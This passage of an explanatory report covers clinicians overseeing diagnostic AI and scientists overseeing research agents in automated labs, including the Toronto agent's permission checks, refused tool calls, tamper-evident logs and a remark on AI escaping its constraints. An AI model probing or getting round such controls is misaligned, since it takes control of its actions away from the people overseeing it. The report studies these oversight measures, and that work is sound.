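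In all these experiments, the clinician had a wrong answer to disagree with, but an eye-tracking study tested what happens when the AI fails to mark anything. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. But the readers' mistake resembles that of the nurse in the sepsis case, who went to the patients with alarms.

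### The gap between a model and a doctor who uses it

Doctors can also fail by ignoring correct advice. A well-known early example comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and the rest had only conventional resources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training.

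In one trial, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit was possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, but in only three runs and with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The confidence interval for its lead over unaided physicians ran from 2 to 30 points. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

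GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better procedure would help. They gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The clinician and the system each analysed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources. The paper reports varying figures for the AI's score on its own, from 87 to 90 percent, which was not significantly higher than the clinicians' scores with its help.

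A better procedure therefore closed most of the gap without a newer model. Part of the gain may have come from clinicians reconsidering their answers, though, because the 75 percent figure is based on the first answers of the same clinicians who later received the AI's second opinion. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

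The AI's opinion was also less independent when it came second. In a sample of those cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A doctor might take that agreement as confirmation even though the system had partly repeated her own diagnoses.

The gap has persisted with a newer model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, cases that included images as well as text. The AI group answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

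| Trial | Model | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, participants' first answers were wrong in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right. After seeing its advice, they corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 uncorrected.

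The participants seemed much better at resisting bad advice, but they probably had few chances to be misled. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Those 69 appear to be all the correct first answers in the AI group, about a quarter of its responses, and GPT-5 was probably right about most of these cases too. The figure can't be compared with the radiologists' results in the Dratsch experiment, where every suggestion in the last column was wrong.

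The AI group's first answers were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent in the group that never saw any AI. The difference could be chance, or people may try less hard when they know help is coming, which would make an "unaided" first answer less useful as a safeguard.

The expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from April 2026 in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians who used AI still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the AI's, so each included things that the other had missed.

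Part of this gap may reflect how much physicians wrote down, because the scoring penalised them for every appropriate action they left out, including counselling and follow-up, which they may not have thought they needed to record. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians outperformed the AI in 31 percent of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed.

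Clinicians neglect good advice with real patients as well. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years of training, saw patients with or without a language model that checked their notes and raised alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated about 92 percent of them safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in 19.5 percent of these cases and partly followed it in 57.3 percent. The experts judged 71.6 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

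The clinical officers with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often with AI (2.2 percent) as without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment, the difference favored the AI group but was not statistically significant. Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The gap between a model and the clinicians who use it persists, although its size varies with the task and procedure. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate.

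Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both occur because clinicians can't tell which advice is right, even though the two look like opposites. Urging clinicians to be more sceptical would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. Half had AI-supported screening, and the other half had the usual Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial didn't rely on radiologists to approve or reject a diagnosis from the software.

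In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also served as decision support while they read. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the main results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
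|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Counting both kinds of cancer, sensitivity in the AI group is

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 percent

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. The radiologists also did 44 percent fewer readings. Using one reader instead of two halves the readings for an examination, so roughly 88 percent of the examinations had only one reader.

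The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might otherwise have appeared years later, and others might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many women benefited.

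Even so, MASAI is much better evidence for AI in screening than the vignette trials are for AI in diagnosis. It randomly assigned real patients to one of two screening workflows, followed them, and compared the workflows as a whole.

A doctor who approves prepared orders starts from the machine's answer and has to notice when it is wrong. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, a radiologist still read and judged every mammogram herself, and the software's score mainly determined whether a second radiologist would read it too. If the software gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist would usually read the mammogram. The software does give some cancers low scores. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening and to 45.0 percent of those that appeared between screenings.

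The radiologists could see the software's output, so it may still have misled them about the cancers it missed. The trial's good overall result doesn't rule this out, because a screening programme could find more cancers in total while its radiologists became worse at catching the software's misses. Suppose the software misses 15 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those falls from 71 to 39 percent, as in the eye-tracking study. Readers would then find about five fewer of those 15. If the prompts helped them find eight more of the other 85, they would still find about three more cancers overall.

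One way to keep clinicians from deferring to software is to hide its result while they make their own assessment. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's assessment, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. It could send an examination for joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone. However, adding a third reader leads to more discussions and doesn't reduce the number of readings radiologists do.

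ScreenTrustCAD also found that AI could replace one of the two radiologists without reducing the number of cancers found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* discusses this result alongside MASAI and a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which a single radiologist with AI support found 13.8 percent more cancers. It combines the three results into one figure but advises against using it, because the studies asked different questions. A hospital can't cite MASAI as evidence that its doctors will catch errors in 300 prepared orders, because that is a different question too.

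### Two studies of deskilling

All these arrangements depend on clinicians who can still do the work themselves. Colonoscopy is a good place to test whether AI weakens that ability. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, while AI marks possible growths on the screen. In one trial with 685 patients, this AI assistance raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

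In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues report that the unaided detection rate of endoscopists in Poland fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they started using AI in colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no significant loss in Norway after the AI was withdrawn.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
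|---|---|---|
| Design | Looked back at the three months before and after AI entered routine use | Followed the same endoscopists before, during and after AI use |
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 were with AI |
| Timing of the later unaided work | While the endoscopists used AI in other examinations | After they had stopped using AI |
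| Outcome | Examinations that found at least one adenoma | Examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3%. Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2% |

Neither study randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI. In Poland, the patients or something else in the clinics may have changed between the two periods. In Norway, the inexperienced endoscopists kept learning throughout. On average, they did the last phase about two years after joining the study, so ordinary practice could have made up for any skill they had lost by using AI.

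The difference in timing may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who uses AI in the morning and works without it in the afternoon may still be waiting for it to mark things, a habit that could fade with more time away from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation, and if they are right, both results could be correct. A temporary loss would still matter in a hospital where the AI is sometimes unavailable, or where doctors are supposed to catch what it misses.

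The different outcome measures could also have produced different results. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, whose size the endoscopists estimated by eye. In the 685-patient trial, the AI helped most with adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them 5 mm or less. If endoscopists had become worse at noticing the smallest growths, the Norwegian study could have missed the decline.

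The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may not have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill. Their detection rate was 28.3 percent before they had it and 26.7 percent while they used it, and some found its sound signals disturbing. The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, so they had more to lose when the AI was removed.

The Norwegian results showed no significant loss among experienced endoscopists, but a loss of five percentage points remains possible. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28 to about 23 percent. Budzyń and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.69 for their own outcome, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian results therefore count against a lasting loss as large as this Polish estimate.

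The study included 5,013 colonoscopies, but its evidence about beginners is more limited. The researchers planned for at least 688 colonoscopies per group in each phase, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 percent. The inexperienced group did only 476 in the last phase, and three of its seven members did 14, 17 and 25.

The Polish result gives hospitals a reason to measure how well endoscopists perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI permanently erodes skill. A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it, immediately and again later.

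### When clinicians catch errors

The experiments differ too much to combine into one success rate, but they give some indication of what makes an error easier to catch.

| Feature | Effect on catching errors | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with the task | Helps, but leaves many errors uncaught | Tested in small simulations |
| A warning about doubtful outputs | Helps | Tested in one trial, together with a benchmark figure |
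| An error that consists of a missing prompt | Makes it harder | Tested in one small study |
| A general course on AI | Unknown | No trial with planted errors has compared trained and untrained doctors |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Unknown | Tested for overall accuracy, but not for catching errors |
| An output that is quick to check | Probably helps | Indirect evidence |
| Errors that are rare | Probably makes it harder | Conjecture |

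In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more advanced residents were much less prone to automation bias. However, the residents worked from written descriptions instead of images.

*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. An endoscopist can look at the spot the software marks and see whether there is a polyp. A doctor checking a proposed diagnosis may have to do much the same reasoning as she would without it. The review calls this a hypothesis, and no trial it covers varied how hard the output was to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as checking gets harder. Easy checking doesn't help with a cancer the software fails to mark, because the clinician has no output to check.

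Sterz and colleagues suggest having doctors make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right about these cases, so its influence helped. The result might be the reverse with planted errors.

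The effect of rare errors is the hardest to test. Qazi and Dratsch made the advice wrong in 50 and 30 percent of the relevant cases, respectively, partly because studying rarer errors requires many more cases. If a system is wrong 2 percent of the time, a doctor has to review about 500 outputs to see ten errors. That would be months of ordinary work for many doctors, and nobody in these trials reviewed more than a few dozen cases.

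## How people can oversee automated laboratories and research agents

Most new hypotheses are wrong, so a scientist who tests them is looking for the few that are right, whereas a doctor who checks the outputs of a good diagnostic system is looking for rare errors. Research agents can now propose hypotheses much faster than a laboratory can test them.

### Why checking becomes the scarce resource

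Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 genes that might affect a disease, and 5 percent of them do. A laboratory tests each gene once. The test detects 80 percent of real effects (its power) and reports an effect for 5 percent of the genes that have none (its false-positive rate).

The test finds 40 of the 50 true hypotheses and wrongly supports about 48 of the 950 false ones. The laboratory ends up with about 88 positive findings, fewer than half of them true.

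With π for the share of hypotheses that are true, P for the power and α for the false-positive rate, the share of positive findings that are true is

πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

This formula doesn't include the number of hypotheses. An agent that proposes 10,000 ideas of the same quality gives the laboratory ten times as many true findings, but also ten times as many false ones to weed out. The share of findings that are true falls to 14 percent if only 1 percent of the agent's ideas are true, and rises to 80 percent if 20 percent are.

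Retesting the 88 positive findings would leave about 32 true ones and two or three false ones. This takes far fewer tests than the first round, but it works only if the second test doesn't share the first one's faults. For example, a contaminated chemical that produced a false result in the first test will probably produce it again if it is reused.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a formal proof. Automated laboratories can run more experiments at once, but cells still need time to grow. People also need time to read the proposals. Vivek Natarajan, a leader of Google's work on research agents, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and it may take an expert to notice it.

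### Co-Scientist and the viral tails

Natarajan's team works on Co-Scientist, a system in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known result concerns a family of genetic elements that help superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. These elements need a tail to inject their DNA into a new cell. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out that the elements take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species of bacteria.

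In 2024, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days, it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched his team's finding. The team had deliberately chosen a question it had already explored, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. This was a sensible way to test the system because validating an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*).

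Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the results were unpublished because of a pending patent, so Co-Scientist could not have drawn on them. That is fair for the finished result, but the system had good clues. The team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from viruses, and Penadés has said that everything the system needed was already public, in separate pieces.

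Google DeepMind says that the hypothesis would have saved Penadés's team years. It might have shortened the search, but the team would still have needed experiments to tell the right explanation from the other four. One of those four was a new idea that the scientists then began to study, according to the technology site BGR, and nobody already had results to check it against.

A single success on a chosen question also doesn't show how often Co-Scientist is right. In another test, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked in human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. The result is encouraging, but five drugs are too few for a reliable comparison.

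Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it would open Co-Scientist to individual researchers. In August, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) reported in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* that they had connected it to a partly automated chemical reactor. Once an agent can influence equipment, people have to decide which of its actions need permission.

### What an agent in Toronto could do by itself

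In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (November 2026) tested one method of overseeing a research agent in a Toronto chemistry laboratory. The agent looked for the best way to turn a simple chemical into a dye. It proposed a plate of 28 wells, with six oxidants at four strengths each and four controls. Chemists reviewed the plan, and people mixed the reactions by hand. The agent then decided which wells to measure with an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and weighs their molecules.

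| Decision or action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The goal, method, sample volume, allowed wells and maximum number of injections | The agent drafts them and the researcher approves them once |
| Which allowed well to inject into the instrument next, and whether to repeat a failed measurement | The agent |
| What a result means and how the oxidants rank | The agent |
| A single injection outside an approved campaign | The agent, but only while the researcher has switched on "agent execution" |
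| Approving a campaign, exceeding its limits or deleting records | Never the agent |
| Stopping the agent | The researcher, at any time |

The agent could not send commands straight to the instrument. Each request had to pass through several checks:

1. Software on the laboratory's server checked that nobody had pressed the emergency stop and that the request fell within the approved limits.
2. The database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to a project the researcher could access, then opened a record for the measurement.
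3. A program on the instrument's own computer checked that the method was on an approved list, the instrument was free and the queue had room.
4. After submission, the software checked whether the run had actually started.

The system saved every tool call with its inputs and result, and the agent could not alter that history. If a check failed, the agent received an error message with the reason.

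The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on agent execution. Eight repeated something the agent had already set up or requested, and three came when the instrument was in use or its queue was full. The checks therefore worked against ordinary mistakes. The campaign did not test whether they would stop an unapproved method or an overspent budget, because the agent never tried either.

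Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, recommends telling agents that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval", according to the trade magazine GEN. This is good advice, but it only works if the agent obeys the instruction. In Toronto, by contrast, the software blocked the one premature injection request regardless of what the agent had understood.

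A person got around the limits more easily. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the change directly into its record, outside the approval step. The change did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But a limit gives less protection than it seems to if people can change it without a new approval.

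The agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Potassium permanganate was the best oxidant, and the next three produced at most about 8 percent as much dye. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. The team also made a pure sample separately and found that it gave the same signal, which is a much better check than asking the agent to look again. But the plate had only one well for each condition, so the ranking still needs repeating.

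The agent had to measure every well, so the campaign couldn't show whether it was good at choosing what to measure next. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards by replaying the saved data under different budgets. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. They did not compare it with standard algorithms for choosing experiments. In the one replay with enough budget for all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at the 21st injection. The budget a person sets may therefore affect how an agent searches as well as how many wells it can measure.

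Nobody used the stop controls during the campaign. The emergency stop blocks new requests but lets an injection already under way finish. That is acceptable for a small dye sample, but equipment that can overheat or injure someone needs its own safety switch.

### Records for finding out what went wrong

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, set out a broader design in October that includes robot arms. It would keep checking for danger while an action is in progress, including during long waits. The software would calculate a safety margin

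m = min{ (T_max − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F, (d − d_min)/s_d }

where T is the temperature, F is the force with which the robot touches something, and d is its distance from protected equipment. Each s is a fixed scale that makes the three comparable.

For example, a temperature 6 degrees below its limit, on a scale of 10 degrees, gives 0.6. If the force gives 0.1 and the distance 0.3, the margin is the lowest of the three, 0.1. A laboratory that requires at least 0.2 would block the action, because a safe temperature can't make up for a force that is too close to its limit. The software would also block the action if a reading were missing or out of date.

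Every step would go into a log of linked events, from the agent's proposal through the safety decision to the equipment's response. Each entry would record what the sensors measured, which versions of the software were running and whether a person overrode a decision. If a sample overheated, investigators could tell whether the agent proposed the wrong temperature, the safety check used an old reading or the heater failed to carry out a correct command. They could also replay the events in a simulation. On real equipment, they could replay only operations that a person had approved.

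Both designs prevent the agent from controlling the equipment directly and record its requests. The October framework covers physical dangers that the Toronto checks leave out, and it would have logged the change to the injection limit as an override. But it is still mostly a proposal. Zhang and colleagues have built basic control software and a log, but the trained model, the full event record and the safety tests are still to come. Someone with high-level access could alter the existing log, so the researchers recommend storage that reveals tampering.

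One proposed way to test the safety software in an automated laboratory is to introduce faults on purpose, much as researchers planted wrong diagnoses to test doctors. A record without accidents is not enough, because dangerous situations may not have arisen. The results should include how many dangerous actions the software blocks, how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake and how long it takes to reach a safe state.

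Even a perfect log can't guarantee that a conclusion is correct. In the A-Lab dispute, such a log would have preserved the questionable analysis of the crystals, but a chemist would still have had to challenge it.

### Watching a hundred studies at once

A supervisor with a hundred finished studies can't read every log and has to decide where to look first. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built linked charts to help with that decision. They applied them to 103 papers from the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which started in February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in just over 417 hours.

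The charts group papers by subject and show how their review scores and common weaknesses change over time. A supervisor might notice that many papers lack a fair comparison with earlier methods, find the subject where this happens most and open the worst examples. Another chart plots each paper's novelty against its score, so the supervisor can find novel papers with high scores.

About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, a range that Pal and Mueller call acceptable. Lower-scoring papers drew more criticism for weak comparisons, missing related work and poor statistics. The scores and criticisms came from the same reviews, so this pattern is less informative than it seems.

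An AI service also wrote those reviews. A fluent paper based on invented data might receive a high score, and it would then look promising in the charts. The novelty score has a similar weakness because it depends on how rare a paper's keywords are among the 103 papers, so a decades-old idea looks new if FARS used it only once.

Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and the reviews can compound, and that no domain experts have formally evaluated Mission Control, so it is unknown whether the tool leads scientists to the papers that most need their attention. A good test would hide some faulty papers in the collection and count how many of them scientists find in an afternoon, with and without the charts. Until then, a supervisor who uses the tool should also read a random sample of the papers that look ordinary.

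### The July roadmap

Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues published a two-year plan for linking automated laboratories across institutions in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026). They too conclude that verifying a discovery has become harder than proposing one, and several of their proposals concern oversight.

Scientists should be able to question an agent and reliably override it. Before an action with serious consequences, the laboratory should also check the agent's beliefs against measurements the agent doesn't control. For example, if an agent believes a vessel is empty, a separate scale could check this before heating begins.

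Agents should have their own identities. If an agent uses a scientist's login at three laboratories, the records there will make it look as if she did everything herself. The roadmap describes signed permissions that cover a single action and then expire, which limits the damage if one is stolen or misused.

A provenance record should cover the whole run that produced a result, including the plan, the tool calls, the versions of the data and models, and each human approval. Model versions matter because a company may update a model during a project, and the same question can then get a different answer. If an instrument discards some of its readings to save space, the record should also include what the instrument discarded and why.

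The roadmap also calls for software that records AI's contributions automatically, because journals' disclosure rules have done little to reduce undisclosed AI writing. This would remove the temptation to omit AI's contributions, but only for work done inside the system. The software would not record that a scientist had copied a paragraph from a chatbot in another window. A complete log may also be too long for a reader who wants to know which decisions the agent influenced. Google DeepMind mentions a shorter format, a card listing the prompts and outputs behind the main scientific insights. Journals could print the card and keep the full log for investigators.

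These are plans, and the group's earlier ones have gone slowly. By its own assessment a year later, it had fully achieved none of its 14 original goals. It had partly achieved six, seven were still open, and it had rewritten one because the technology had changed.

### Who screens biological experiments

The most serious reason for oversight is that someone could use an automated laboratory to cause harm. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, so a person in one country can design an experiment that robots perform in another. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that cloud laboratories make sophisticated work easier for people without training, and that current biosecurity policy doesn't address this.

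Screening at these laboratories is still largely voluntary, according to the roadmap. It cites a proposal that the laboratories verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and form a security group modelled on the way gene-synthesis companies regulate themselves. The group could agree on common standards, so that a customer refused by one laboratory can't simply go to a less careful one. But voluntary rules don't bind a company that stays outside the group. The roadmap makes screening a goal for its first year.

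Neither laboratory design would do this screening. The Toronto software checks whether a request is within its limits, but not whether the experiment is hazardous. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate safety assessment before anyone approves a campaign. Zhang and colleagues leave biological hazards to other controls and human approval.

Cong considers the risk of an AI escaping its constraints and causing physical harm relatively low, because the AI would still need a human accomplice to make and release anything dangerous. He also points to manufacturing rules, inspections and quality control. His argument is reasonable for an AI acting alone, but it is less reassuring when a person wants to misuse a laboratory, because that person is the accomplice, and rules for making medicines may never apply to a research experiment.

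The roadmap gives scientists the override, and in Toronto the researcher who runs the campaign can stop the agent. That isn't enough at a cloud laboratory, because the researcher is a customer and may be the source of the danger. The laboratory's staff should be able to stop any run without the customer's consent, and someone with that authority has to be on duty whenever the robots are working.

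### In every cycle, or only at the limits

Nature Asia (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and the drug-discovery system Robin both say a scientist would always be in the loop. When people run the experiments, they see each proposal first and can reject it. When an agent is connected to an instrument, people lose that opportunity unless the laboratory deliberately keeps it.

Liu and colleagues want people to set the goal and limits, then step in only for exceptional decisions. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight and adjusting the direction. Cong thinks a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He also wants people to set the objectives and constraints while AI carries out the work, but he wants them to govern the risks and interpret the results too. In Toronto,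 by contrast, the agent interpreted each result itself and used that interpretation to choose the next measurement.

People who want a scientist involved in every cycle can point out that limits on an agent's actions don't show whether it has misinterpreted a result. An agent that mistakes an impurity for the product can spend the night pursuing the wrong reaction while staying within its budget and using an approved method. Scientists also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which bottle caused problems last week.

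The main argument against approving every step is that it is slow and may achieve little. In the Toronto campaign, somebody would have had to stay up to approve injections, when a poor choice would have wasted only a few minutes of instrument time. After the tenth sensible request, that person might well have stopped reading carefully. The agent also handled some difficult results well. In the weakest reactions, it detected signs of an impurity mixed with the dye and reported the amounts as upper limits.

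For a task like this, the case for setting limits and checking the conclusion afterwards is stronger. The people in Toronto contributed most by reviewing the plan, changing the goal and confirming the product with a pure sample, none of which required them to approve each injection. But the agent only measured reactions that people had already prepared. If it had also made new mixtures, one misreading could have shaped every later experiment, and a review at the end might have come too late to save the work. Cong's position is more convincing in that case, because a scientist who interprets each round of results can correct a mistake before the next round depends on it.

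### What trainees may not learn

Interpreting results takes judgement, which scientists have traditionally learned by doing experiments themselves. Cong expects the distinction between senior and junior scientists to blur as machines take over the hands-on work. Beginners could then work on interesting problems sooner, but they could also end up in charge of experiments before they have learned how experiments go wrong.

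In Toronto, the agent flagged two wells as probable failed transfers. People had filtered every sample by hand, and anyone who has done that knows how easily a sample gets lost. A student who has only read an agent's reports might see no dye in a well and conclude that the oxidant doesn't work.

Google DeepMind warns that agents could leave new scientists without the judgement to use them well. It suggests periods of training without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems by themselves. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues have a similar worry and propose virtual laboratories where students lack access to real ones, along with tests of whether students know when to trust an AI. Virtual laboratories are cheap and safe, but students can only learn to recognise the faults that the designers thought to include.

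The evidence from medicine offers limited guidance here, because the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experienced doctors lose skill, and trainees who never acquire it have a different problem. A laboratory could study the trainees' problem directly by giving students with and without bench training the same set of results, including some from failed experiments, and comparing how many failures each group recognises.

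## When human review can safely be reduced

The chemists in Toronto could let an agent choose its own injections because a poor choice wasted only a few minutes of instrument time. Mistakes in medicine can be far more serious, but a few clinical systems already act without a person approving each case. The evidence for them varies widely.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye long before a patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a screening decision by itself. Staff at an ordinary medical practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the system recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year, without needing a doctor to read the photographs first.

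The pivotal trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, which met the trial's targets.

Suppose a practice screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At these rates, the software would refer 87 of them, along with about 84 healthy people. It would clear the other 829, including 13 who have the disease, and nobody would review their photographs. The argument for using the software without human review therefore can't depend on it rarely missing the disease.

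A better reason to reduce human review here is that people can usually correct the software's errors in time. A specialist examines everyone the software refers and can dismiss the false alarms. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a patient the software misses has a good chance of being found at the next test. The task is also narrow enough that the trial could test almost exactly what the software does in practice.

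Whether human review can safely be reduced also depends on the alternative. If all 1,000 patients had to visit a specialist and only 60 of the 100 with the disease went, even a perfect specialist would find only 60 cases. The software would do better if more than about 69 percent of the 87 patients with the disease it refers kept their appointments.

The system's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the software's errors. This gives the company a reason to be careful about where the software is used, though it doesn't make the software more accurate. Accepting liability also protects the family doctor, who may not be trained to read the photographs, from blame for a missed case.

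### Utah's prescribing pilots

Prescribing covers many more diseases and drugs than eye screening. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. By October 2026, Utah had four pilots in which AI programs handle prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

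Software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The software also checks a database of dispensed prescriptions. It sends the renewal to the pharmacy if it fits clinical guidelines, or to a doctor if the case is complicated or the information conflicts. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

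In October 2026, Utah also allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Both pilots reduce review in stages. The table lists their terms, taken from *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

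| What a doctor does | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | 5 to 10 percent each month | A sample each week |

The move from approval to later review crosses the line between A2 and A3 on the scale that Liu and Liu propose.

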